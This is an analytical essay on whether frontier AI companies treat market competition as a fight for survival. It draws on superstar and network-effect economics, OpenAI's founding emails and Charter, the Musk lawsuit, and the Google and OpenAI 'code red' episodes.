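# Whether AI companies have reason to treat market competition as a fight for survival

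## What it would mean for AI competition to be a matter of survival

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, train general-purpose AI models that perform at or near the best level of the day. They compete for customers, researchers, computer chips and investors' money much as other technology firms do. Unusually, their leaders concede that their product could be catastrophic but continue to make it more powerful, as Ruth Umoh (2026) observed in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*.

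One possible explanation is fear. Some of the people who build and fund frontier AI hold that only the leading company will matter in the end. An executive who thinks so may see a lost lead as the death of the company, and may then accept dangers that are more familiar from governments fearing for the existence of their states. This explanation runs together four claims:

1. The frontier AI leader gets nearly everything.
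2. So falling behind ends a company.
3. So the company has a survival stake like a state's. (A survival stake is what an actor has at risk when defeat would end its existence as an independent body.)
4. So the company accepts danger as a threatened state would.

Any of these can be false even if the ones before it are true. The leader might take nearly all the profit while a rich parent company keeps the loser in business for decades. A company might close and its staff might be working for a competitor a month later, which is nothing like conquest. And executives who are sure that their company is about to fail might still refuse to skip a safety test, because an accident would make it fail sooner.

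Only the first claim is about how the AI market actually works. The rest of the chain requires only that the right people believe that claim. An executive who wrongly thinks second place is worthless will still make decisions as if coming second meant ruin. The belief can even cause the ruin, because investors and researchers who share it will abandon a company that falls behind, and the company will run out of money even though the market had room for it. So even if several AI companies can prosper side by side, they may still act as if they can't.

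### Three reasons to expect a single winner

The first reason comes from the economics of markets that pay for rank. Sherwin Rosen, in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), explained how a slightly better performer can earn vastly more than the next one. Listeners do not accept two mediocre singers in place of one great one, and recordings let the great one serve everybody at little extra cost. Robert Frank and Philip Cook extended the idea to much of the economy in a book of 1995. In their encyclopedia entry *Winner-Take-All Society* they describe markets where small differences in performance often turn into very large differences in reward, and they mention the handful of software developers who replaced thousands of tax accountants. A model that writes slightly better code could, by the same logic, win most of the business of writing code. (The analogy is imperfect. A recording costs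 almost nothing to copy, while every answer from an AI model uses up chip time, so a leader that is short of chips cannot serve everyone.)

Frank and Cook's term "winner-take-all" is looser than it sounds. Writing in The American Prospect, Frank described "a handful of top performers" who take most of the rewards. In a strictly winner-take-all market, the leading firm gets nearly all the profit and the others get almost none. In a winner-take-most market, the leader gets much more than its rivals, but several of them survive. Superstar economics gives good reason to expect a winner-take-most market, which doesn't drive firms out of business.

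Network effects push harder towards one firm. A network effect exists when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, as a telephone does. Earlier theory had dealt mostly with a single monopolist; Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, modelled several competing firms. In their model a buyer values the product at some amount *r* for its own sake, plus *v(y)* for a network that he expects to have *y* members. The keenest buyer has *r = A*, and production costs are zero. Buyers form expectations, firms choose how much to sell, and in equilibrium the expectations have to come true. If the products do not work together, a firm with an expected network of *x* can charge

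*p = A + v(x) − z*,

where *z* is the total sales of all firms. Now suppose everyone expects one firm to have all the customers. A rival's expected network is zero, so it can charge only *A − z*, and it stays out only if the leader alone sells at least *A* units. In this model a firm's equilibrium sales equal its price, so the leader's sales satisfy *x = A + v(x) − x*. Put the two conditions together and *v(x)* must be at least *A*: the network has to be worth as much to each user as the product itself is worth to the keenest buyer. That is a demanding condition. With weaker network effects, rivals keep some of the market.

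Where network effects are strong enough, the same costs and tastes can support one firm or several, depending on what buyers expect. If buyers expect one firm to dominate, they pay more for its product, and it becomes dominant. An executive's private belief has no effect in this model unless customers share it. When all products are compatible, Katz and Shapiro find only one equilibrium, in which every firm sells the same amount.

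Farrell and Klemperer's survey of the later literature describes how markets with incompatible products can "tip" to monopoly, after which new firms find it hard to enter. Liebowitz and Margolis object that economists have modelled network externalities badly and applied the concept where it does not belong. But much of their objection is about whether network effects make society worse off, and a market could tip to one firm without any loss to society.

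Unlike a telephone user, a chatbot user gains little directly from other people's subscriptions. The usual AI version of the argument relies on a data feedback loop, in which more users yield more data, which improves the product, which attracts more users. Another argument is that training a frontier model could be expensive enough to make AI a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could. Whether either mechanism is strong in AI is an empirical question.

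The second reason is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. The standard source is I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good, a British statistician, reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every such activity could design even better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". People who repeat the idea often omit his condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He had already made the core of the argument in a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, where he thought the outcome might be utopia or extermination.

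Good was comparing machines with humanity, not one company with another. An intelligence explosion produces a single corporate winner only if the leader starts first and the others cannot copy it or start their own soon after. The philosopher Nick Bostrom addressed this problem in *Superintelligence* (2014), which leads to the third reason, that the winner will control the future. He used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough for its holder to dominate every rival, including states. Bostrom noted that leading technological projects have historically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next, according to Katja Grace's chapter summary, *Superintelligence 7* (2014). A lead of that length means little if progress is slow, but if progress becomes very fast, the follower may still be far inferior when the leader's system becomes superintelligent, even if the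 follower's own takeoff has begun. Leaks of ideas, regulation and seizure of the winnings would all work against the leader.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote a dissent that Grace published alongside the summary. He argued that new technologies usually spread because their owners earn more by selling or leasing them than by hoarding them, and that a small group with a technical lead still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. But the figure depends on the budget. By the same arithmetic, a company that spent $100 billion would need a jump of about 100-fold, which is still enormous but much less reassuring. On the other hand, ideas can spread especially directly in AI through open-weight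 models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

Whether competition is a matter of survival also depends on whether the AI race has a definite endpoint. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) called the case for an endpoint speculative and thought that AI might instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead. In a perpetual race, a company that loses the lead this year can win it back. They also doubted that going first is always an advantage, since later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. But they cited theoretical work in which perpetual races tend to collapse into monopolies, so followers may not survive even if the race has no endpoint.

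### What "corporate death" can mean

People who talk about AI companies dying may have any of four outcomes in mind, and the losses fall on different people.

| Outcome | Shareholders | Lenders | Staff | Founders | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquidation: the company closes and sells its assets | Usually lose their whole investment | Come before shareholders, but may recover only part | Lose their jobs and their shares | Lose the company and their stake | Loses a supplier and a competitor |
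| Sale or absorption by another company | Gain or lose, depending on the price | Usually recover their loans | Some keep their jobs, others go | Lose control, sometimes for a great deal of money | Loses an independent competitor |
| Loss of the lead | Lose value that they had hoped for | Usually lose nothing | Hold shares worth less | Lose standing and influence | Loses little, and may get a better product from the new leader |
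| Failure of the founder's mission | May lose nothing, or even profit | Lose nothing | Those who joined for the mission lose their reason to stay | Lose what they started the company to do | Loses only if the founders were right |

Liquidation and absorption end a company's independent existence, so these are the outcomes that could make competition a matter of survival in the strict sense. Absorption is an unusual threat to survival because the company's shareholders may want it.

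The financial stake in losing the lead is the prize gap, the difference between what a company expects to be worth if it leads and what it expects to be worth if it falls behind. If leading is worth $100 billion and trailing $20 billion, a plan that raises the chance of leading by ten percentage points is worth $8 billion. If trailing meant liquidation, with nothing left for the owners, the same plan would be worth $10 billion. For owners who care only about expected value, liquidation is just the worst financial outcome, and the threat of it adds $2 billion to the plan's value. The comparison with states holds only if the people in charge also value the company's existence apart from the money.

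That extra value most likely comes from a founder's mission. According to AFP's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), OpenAI's first backers, including Elon Musk, acted partly from fear that AI would end up in the hands of Google, which they did not trust with it. Someone with that motive could see a profitable second place as a total defeat, for the public as well as for himself. This version of corporate death is the closest to a state's fear and the hardest to check, because it depends on what a rival would have done with the power.

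In the other versions, a company is less like a state. Shareholders can invest in several AI companies and engineers can change employers, but the citizens of a conquered country have no similar protection. Companies are also subject to governments. In the discussion under Grace's summary, Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets taken by force than to start seizing the world's resources. Governments have their own stakes in the race. President Trump said in September 2026 that the United States will be in "a very bad position" if it does not "win AI", as ABP Live's *'AI Could Kill Us...'* (2026) reported. An executive can use that argument, but it concerns what the country stands to lose, and the country could lose one AI company and keep the others.

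### Whose danger a company accepts

Risk appetite is how much added danger an actor accepts for a better chance of success. The definition doesn't specify who is endangered. A company that borrows heavily to buy chips is risking the money of its owners and lenders, who mostly agreed to the risk and stand to share in any gains. A company that releases a model without adequate tests may be risking harm to people who never dealt with it. Askell and colleagues use the example of a car recalled for faulty brakes, which endanger pedestrians as well as the driver. Since the manufacturer does not bear the full cost of the harm to pedestrians, it will tend to spend too little on preventing it.

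Frank and Cook's remedy for wasteful contests has the same gap. They suggest "positional arms control", such as steroid bans in sport. Each athlete would take steroids to get ahead, but all of them are better off if nobody is allowed to. The athletes bear the health risks themselves, so they have good reason to want the ban. But AI companies might all prefer to keep racing if most of the harm from an accident would fall on other people.

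Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 and had also worked at OpenAI, accused the companies of "gambling with our lives", according to ABP Live. Evan Hubinger, who was still at Anthropic, backed his warning and estimated the danger at above 10% within the next decade. The word "existential" causes confusion here because it has two meanings. In AI safety, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines an existential risk as one from which humanity could never recover its full potential. A company facing "existential" competition faces at worst its own closure. If it accepts an existential risk to humanity to avoid closing, nearly all of what it puts at risk belongs to other people.

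Customers who avoid unsafe products, courts that award damages, and regulators that step in can all discourage a company from neglecting safety. Askell and colleagues expected these restraints to be weaker in AI than in most industries, partly because buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is. They also thought it unrealistic to assume that companies care only about profit, and warned that this assumption can be self-fulfilling.

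### Evidence for and against each claim

If the leader gets nearly everything, one company should collect most of the industry's profit through successive generations of models. Frequent changes of leader, customers who use several suppliers at once, or followers that make good money would count against this. "Leader" also has to be defined, because a lead on a public benchmark is not the same as revenue, as International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* (2026) pointed out. The self-improvement and world-control arguments are harder to test because they are forecasts, and a believer can answer any evidence of a crowded market by saying that the predicted outcome hasn't happened yet. The most useful thing to watch is whether the gap between first and second is widening as AI does more of the research.

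What happened to companies that fell behind is the evidence for whether falling behind ends a company. Closures and forced sales would support that claim, while companies that recovered, found a smaller business, or survived on a parent company's money would not.

Whether competition is a matter of survival depends partly on what executives and funders believe, so evidence of their beliefs is needed. Their public statements are poor evidence, because talk of a single winner helps them raise money and win over governments. Private messages and sworn testimony are better, and decisions that required a sacrifice are better still. For example, a founder who turns down a rich offer because the company would lose its independence is acting as if the company's existence mattered in itself.

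The claim about danger needs the most careful comparison. Evidence for it would be a company that cut safety tests, overruled its safety staff or released a model it thought hazardous, and did so more when it felt threatened than when it felt secure, though greed or an honest belief that the model was safe could also explain this. Haste alone is not enough, because a company can rush out a harmless product. The company's behavior can be compared with that of a threatened government, such as the Soviet one that hurried to make plutonium after 1945. Strong evidence against the claim would be a company that knowingly gave up its lead to reduce a danger to outsiders while it still believed that only the leader would survive. Giving up the lead would be much weaker evidence if the company no longer believed this, or if its rivals had paused too.

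## OpenAI's founding and the fear that one owner would control AGI

OpenAI began as an attempt to keep Google from being the only company with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI. He therefore thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" under a nonprofit, so that the technology would belong to the world.

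This email and many others became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Habryka's *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman* (2024) is the fullest collection, and OpenAI (2024) published a selection with its own commentary in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Both collections have gaps, and OpenAI chose messages that supported its side of the dispute. Still, the founders wrote most of these messages in private, years before the lawsuit.

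Google already owned DeepMind, the AI laboratory led by Demis Hassabis. In February 2016 Musk told Greg Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He wrote that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He thought DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years.

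The founders' remedy was to distribute power. Brockman argued that many AI agents of similar ability could keep any one bad actor in check. But in June 2015, Altman planned to build the first general AI and have a foundation own it. Five people (Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz) would decide how to use the technology when it wasn't obvious what was best for the world. That is better than control by one person, but it is still a very small group, and the plan depended on their laboratory building general AI first.

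### From fear of Google to a fight over control

The founders worried about money from the start. Musk said in November 2015 that a $100 million budget would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He wanted to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not give. The nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others, according to OpenAI's figures in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024).

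By 2017 that was far too little. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading researcher, explained in June that researchers had learned to combine hundreds of processors in a single large experiment. The smallest cluster of machines that could keep a laboratory competitive was therefore 10 to 100 times larger than before. A month later he asked to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, and guessed that AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion of hardware. The founders' reasoning by this point went roughly as follows:

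1. Somebody will build AGI, perhaps soon.
2. Whoever controls it may control the future.
3. Google will get there first unless a serious rival exists.
4. A serious rival needs more computing power than donors will pay for.
5. So OpenAI needs investors, and investors want a company that can pay them back.

In the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders agreed to create a company. Because a company has owners, they then had to settle which of them would control it, and they had set out to prevent any one owner from controlling AGI.

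Musk wanted 50–60% of the shares and the post of chief executive. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew. He expected to have a quarter of the influence once it had sixteen members. According to notes by Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, Brockman and Sutskever's one fixed demand was an ironclad agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. So the two sides could agree that Musk should not keep control in the long run and still disagree about whether he would give it up.

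On September 20 Sutskever and Brockman told Musk they doubted his claim that he did not want to control the final AGI, because the negotiation had shown them that absolute control was "extremely important" to him. They shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", but saw no sense in responding with a structure in which Musk could become the dictator. Musk replied nine minutes later that this was the final straw and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay.

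### The search for capital and the capped-profit company

In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, sent Musk a count of papers at a leading AI conference that showed Google far ahead. Musk told the others that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", and that without dramatic action everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance".

Karpathy made the financial argument the same night. DeepMind had cost about $250 million to run in 2016, excluding computing, while its parent company had earned about $20 billion. OpenAI could not match that. He argued that if it published its research without being able to compete, it might be helping Google for free, since Google could copy any advance and apply it at scale. He suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, with Tesla as its "cash cow". Musk agreed that nothing else had a chance, but thought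 even Tesla would probably fail to act as a counterweight to Google. According to OpenAI, its staff did not want to work at Tesla. Musk left the board in February.

The founders feared "irrelevance" in the sense that OpenAI would no longer influence the outcome. A small nonprofit could still have continued doing research for years on donations, so in the terms used earlier, they feared the failure of their mission rather than liquidation.

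Altman looked for other funding. He abandoned the idea of an initial coin offering, a public sale of digital tokens, after members of OpenAI's safety team raised concerns and Musk objected that it would destroy the laboratory's credibility. By March 2018 he was working on an investment structure that capped returns, and a year later OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company controlled by the nonprofit's board. Only a minority of the directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit.

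OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presents the cap on investors' returns as a safety measure, on the grounds that it gives them less reason to push for the release of something catastrophically dangerous. This makes sense in principle, because the cap limits how much more an investor can gain by winning. But Microsoft's initial $1 billion investment had a cap of $100 billion. Below that amount, Microsoft gained from every extra dollar of profit like any other investor, so the cap discouraged only gambles with a payoff above $100 billion.

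OpenAI adopted the cap in 2019 because it needed capital, and later removed it for the same reason. In late 2024 it raised $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless the company adopted a structure with ordinary, uncapped shares, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* (2026). In October 2025 it reached an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware to restructure. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the new company's stock.

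In December 2018 Musk gave OpenAI a 0% chance of being relevant without a dramatic change in its resources, and said it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI then made that change, so his forecast was never really tested. He and Karpathy were wrong that only Tesla could fund OpenAI, as Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by 2024. Google also did not make everyone else irrelevant. It alarmed OpenAI again in 2025, but by then OpenAI was ahead.

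### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, after Musk left and before it created the capped-profit company. In it, OpenAI said it was worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

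This is a remarkable promise for a company to make, but it has many loopholes. OpenAI decides which rivals share its values and how close they are, and its leaders are likely to think their own project is closer. In the Charter, OpenAI also commits to staying at the cutting edge, on the ground that safety work and policy advocacy alone would not give it enough influence, so a manager could cite the Charter to justify either racing or giving up.

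As far as is publicly known, OpenAI has not formally withdrawn the promise, and the clause was still on its website in June 2026. But it is missing from the five principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April 2026. Euronews (2026) reported the change as the end of OpenAI's willingness to step aside. Altman instead expects periods of collaboration with governments and "other AGI efforts" until they have solved serious problems. This commitment is much weaker, since companies can collaborate for a while and then go back to competing. OpenAI (2026) named the five principles as its guide in a policy agenda of June 2026.

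OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause. It paused some training in 2026, but for other reasons. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded with a focus on safety, would be an obvious candidate for assistance. But in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia (2026) blames the deep split between the two companies for something like a race towards more powerful models.

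The clause may soon no longer apply. When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" and said that he personally thought "we're there", according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026). Tech Trenches objects that OpenAI had not shown that Astra meets the Charter's definition. But if OpenAI's leaders believe they already have AGI, they will also believe that no rival can come close to building it before them.

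### Why the same fear supports racing and standing aside

A founder who fears for the world has reason to race a dangerous rival but to avoid racing a safe one. Suppose he values the future at 100 if his own laboratory builds AGI, 90 if a rival he trusts does, 20 if a would-be dictator does, and 0 if AGI causes a catastrophe. If he stands aside, the rival wins and the chance of catastrophe is 5%. If he races, he has an even chance of winning, but the haste raises the chance of catastrophe to 15%.

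| Situation | Value of standing aside | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|
| He trusts the rival | 0.95 × 90 = 85.5 | 0.85 × 95 = 80.75 |
| He thinks the rival would be a dictator | 0.95 × 20 = 19 | 0.85 × 60 = 51 |
| He counts any defeat as worth nothing | 0 | 0.85 × 50 = 42.5 |

The last row shows the survival stake in its pure form. Someone who cares only about his company's victory races even trustworthy rivals. He would never sincerely sign the stop-and-assist clause, but someone who cares about the world would, and would then have to decide whom to trust.

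Brockman argued for restraint in his reply to Musk in January 2018. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote, and he said OpenAI should communicate a "better red than dead" outlook. The phrase is a Cold War slogan for preferring communist rule to nuclear war. Brockman meant that OpenAI should accept defeat rather than destroy the world in a close race to build AGI, whereas a threatened state might accept that danger to avoid defeat. His sincerity is open to some doubt because he was trying to keep a major donor and called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool". OpenAI also gave up little by making this promise while AGI still seemed years away.

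In practice the founders acted as if DeepMind, the leading laboratory, would create a dictatorship, which was not obviously right. One reader of *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman* commented that Hassabis seems to hold quite standard humanist values, and that having him in the lead could look like nearly the best case to anyone who did not want to be in charge personally. The same reader argued that Musk's support for OpenAI intensified a race in which DeepMind had had no real competition. If so, the founders gave DeepMind a reason to hurry, and so increased the danger before they had any hazardous product to release. They might reply that an unchallenged Google would have been worse, and there is no way to test that.

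### Whether the founders wanted control for themselves

Each founder's solution tended to leave him with a good deal of power. To counter the threat of a Google dictatorship, Musk proposed a company that he would initially control, and then a merger with Tesla. After predicting that OpenAI would fail, he started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. Altman also wanted to be chief executive. Sutskever and Brockman told him that his stated reasons kept changing and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also admitted that the prospect of financial returns in two or three years had stopped them from pressing the question of control. In 2026, Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", Euronews reported.

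Some of the evidence points the other way. Altman and Musk were already worried about Google in 2015 and 2016, before there was any equity to fight over. In their September 2017 letter, Sutskever and Brockman wrote that OpenAI's chance of success was greatest with Musk, and offered to give up their equity and personal control to work with him. But they refused to give him a path to absolute power, and lost their most important backer. For them, fear of a single owner seems to have outweighed the wish to win.

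We can't tell from the emails whether Musk and Altman sincerely feared that one person might control the future or just wanted power. Someone who has that fear and trusts himself more than his rivals will seek control for what he considers good reasons, and he will look exactly like someone who just wants power. The best way to tell them apart is to see whether he helps somebody else's laboratory when it is ahead. Musk did fund OpenAI without owning it, but he stopped when he could not get the terms he wanted.

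The court did not settle the question either. Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of "stealing a charity", and the trial opened in Oakland in April 2026. OpenAI's lawyers called the suit a tactic to slow a rival, which Musk denied (The Next Web, *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*). OpenAI's executives argued that the company had to change to survive in an extremely expensive industry (International Business Times, *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*, 2026). By then they were defending a large business, and their argument sounds much more like a claim about corporate survival than the 2017 emails do.

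On May 18 the nine-member advisory jury took about two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jurors found that he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims without ruling on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) described that appeal as continuing in the summer, along with a separate xAI appeal over alleged theft of trade secrets.

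## Google in 2022 and OpenAI in 2025: two "code red" alarms

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Within three weeks, managers at Google, the company that OpenAI's founders had set out to counter, declared a "code red". Three years later, Altman declared one at OpenAI because of Google. Each company has now been alarmed by the other, and enough time has passed to compare what people inside them feared with what happened.

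### Why a chatbot threatened a search engine

Digital ads brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue in 2021, according to *A New Chat Bot Is a ‘Code Red’ for Google's Search Business* (Grant and Metz, 2022). A search engine returns a page of links with plenty of room for ads, whereas a user who is satisfied with a chatbot's single answer has no reason to click on anything else.

Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, which its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later described on the podcast Cheeky Pint as essentially the same product as ChatGPT. Google researchers had also invented the transformer, the design ChatGPT uses. But a Google chatbot could reduce Google's own ad sales, as Android Authority's *Google might be hitting the panic button to protect Search from ChatGPT* pointed out.

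A competitor's launch changes this calculation, as some invented figures show. Suppose Google answers 100 questions a day and earns $1 in ads on each, but only 20 cents on a question that goes to its chatbot. Thirty of the questions come from people who would rather use a chatbot. If no other company offers one, launching it costs Google 30 × $0.80 = $24 a day, so Google waits. Once a competitor offers one, Google loses $30 a day if it does nothing, because those 30 questions go to the competitor, and $24 if it launches. A company can therefore hold back a product for years and then rush to release it, even though the product is no better or safer than before.

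Some people inside Google feared more than lost ad sales. One executive described the work on chatbots as make or break for the company's future, Grant and Metz reported, and others feared the kind of change that had made earlier technology giants obsolete. These remarks were anonymous, and Pichai later said that he had not used the phrase "code red" himself, according to Fortune (2023). But his response suggests that he saw the threat as more than a passing worry. He reportedly took numerous groups off their existing work to deal with it, and he brought Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, into several meetings on AI strategy, as described in ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search*.

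Google had a second scare in the spring of 2023, when Samsung was reportedly considering replacing it with Microsoft's Bing as the default search engine on its phones. That put a contract worth $3 billion a year in doubt. Losing it would have hurt, but a company of Google's size would have survived. Samsung later signed an agreement to distribute Google's chatbot.

### How Google launched Bard

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. Its first demonstration included a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope, according to *Chatbots Got Big—and Their Ethical Red Flags Got Bigger*. Weeks earlier, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, had warned that releasing a conversational search engine too quickly could damage the company's reputation.

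In January, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), citing the New York Times, reported that Google had proposed a "green lane" to shorten the process of assessing and reducing potential harms. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Insurance Journal, 2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg report that drew on 18 current and former workers, gives the fullest account of what followed. One employee who tested Bard before the launch called it "a pathological liar". Another found that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third that its scuba-diving answers would probably cause serious injury or death. According to the same report, the code red had changed how much risk Google would accept, and the company labelled its new products "experiments".

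Some Google staff tried to stop the launch of Bard. In February an employee called it "worse than useless" and wrote "please do not launch" in an internal message that almost 7,000 people saw, according to Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard*. In March two employees whose job was to review AI products tried to block the release because they thought Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements (Communications Today, *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*). Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, overruled her team's risk assessment. The stated reason was that she and a group of senior leaders considered a "limited experimental launch" appropriate, with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

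Some people in a large company will normally object to a launch, and those who talk to reporters are often the unhappiest. The overruled assessment is better evidence than their complaints because it was a specific decision, which Google defends and does not deny. Google had also held LaMDA back the year before, when its search business looked safe, then released a similar product over its own reviewers' objections when that business looked threatened. This is the pattern one would expect if fear makes a company accept more danger.

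Fear is only one possible explanation for Google's early launch. ChatGPT's success also showed that the public would tolerate a chatbot that made things up. This lowered the expected damage to Google's reputation, so a calm manager might have launched early too. Pichai said in 2025 that Google had not yet reached the level where people "would've been okay with Google putting out that product", and that it would otherwise have launched perhaps a few months later (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). If he is right, the alarm brought the launch forward by only a few months.

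Google accepted a risk to people who might trust a bad answer from Bard. Such an answer could be fatal for a diver, but a company can correct or withdraw a chatbot, and nobody in these reports suggests that Bard could have caused a catastrophe. Governments that fear conquest take far greater risks. The mistakes continued after the first rush, and Google's AI search summaries later included advice to eat glue and rocks.

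### What the threat did to Google's business

Google's search business grew over the next two years, with no sign of the collapse its executives had feared in 2022. Alphabet, its parent company, reported about $162 billion in revenue from search and related advertising for 2022 and about $198 billion for 2024. This growth does not prove the executives were wrong, since the business might have done worse if Google had not responded.

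A US court heard sworn testimony on the same question. Judge Amit Mehta had ruled in August 2024 that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, mainly through deals that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. By the time he decided on remedies in September 2025, both sides were arguing about AI. No witness at the first trial had described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing did.

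Mehta's conclusion, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), was that chatbots were a "nascent competitive threat" but "not yet close to replacing" search engines. No rival had taken search market share from Google. The evidence for a threat was mostly about the future:

- Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years. He attributed this to chatbots, though he thought they still had to improve to compete with Google.
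- Google's searches in the United States had nevertheless risen by 1.5 to 2% since it began putting AI summaries above its results, so AI may have strengthened its position.
- People still rarely used chatbots for shopping questions. They also went on using search engines to find particular websites, which accounts for nearly 12% of Google searches.

The point about shopping largely explains why the revenue held up. Google loses very little when someone asks a chatbot why the sky is blue, because few advertisers will pay to appear beside that question, but it loses a lot more when someone asks the chatbot to find car insurance. Witnesses from Google and Apple expected chatbots to move into shopping, and ChatGPT had already launched a shopping feature, so the worst of the threat could still be ahead.

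Google also had a strong legal incentive to emphasise the threat. It told the court that the AI market was highly competitive and that heavy restrictions would hobble the company. In May 2025, between the end of the hearing and closing arguments, Pichai was saying that there would not be just one winner in AI (Lake, 2025, *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says there won’t be just one winner*). He may well believe it, but it was a convenient thing to say for the head of a company that had been found to be a monopolist in a civil case.

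The argument seems to have helped. Bloomberg's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025) credits AI with sparing Google the harshest remedies. Mehta also refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser because it had not used Chrome to carry out the illegal restraints. But he banned exclusive deals, including for Google's chatbot, and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. Tech Policy Press' *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI* argues that he overrated the threat, since no AI competitor had a customer base near Google's and Google was pushing AI into all its products. Mehta shared part of this concern and wanted to prevent Google from extending its dominance in search to chatbots.

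Google was well behind OpenAI in chatbots in early 2025. In December 2024, OpenAI estimated its share of the American market at about 85%, against 7% for Gemini, formerly Bard. In March 2025, Google estimated that Gemini received roughly 140 million queries a day and ChatGPT 1.2 billion. But by October 2025, Gemini had 650 million monthly users. *OpenAI CEO declares "code red" as Gemini gains 200 million users* reports that Gemini gained about 200 million of them in the previous three months.

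### OpenAI's alarm in December 2025

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 and put it into its search engine the same day. Gemini 3 beat ChatGPT on several benchmarks. On December 1, Altman declared a code red in a memo to OpenAI's staff, writing, "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT."

Sam Altman ordered a "surge" of work on ChatGPT, with temporary transfers between teams and daily calls for those responsible, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025) lists the priorities as personalisation, image generation, speed and reliability. To free up people, OpenAI delayed its advertising plans, AI agents for health and shopping, and Pulse, a personal assistant. Altman also promised a new reasoning model the following week and said it already beat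 Gemini 3 in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11.

As far as these reports show, Altman did not delay any safety projects. He delayed advertising, giving up income to avoid losing users who might have switched to other chatbots because of ads. Delaying AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, probably reduced the danger to outsiders a little. OpenAI also gave up the advertising income only briefly, since it began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026.

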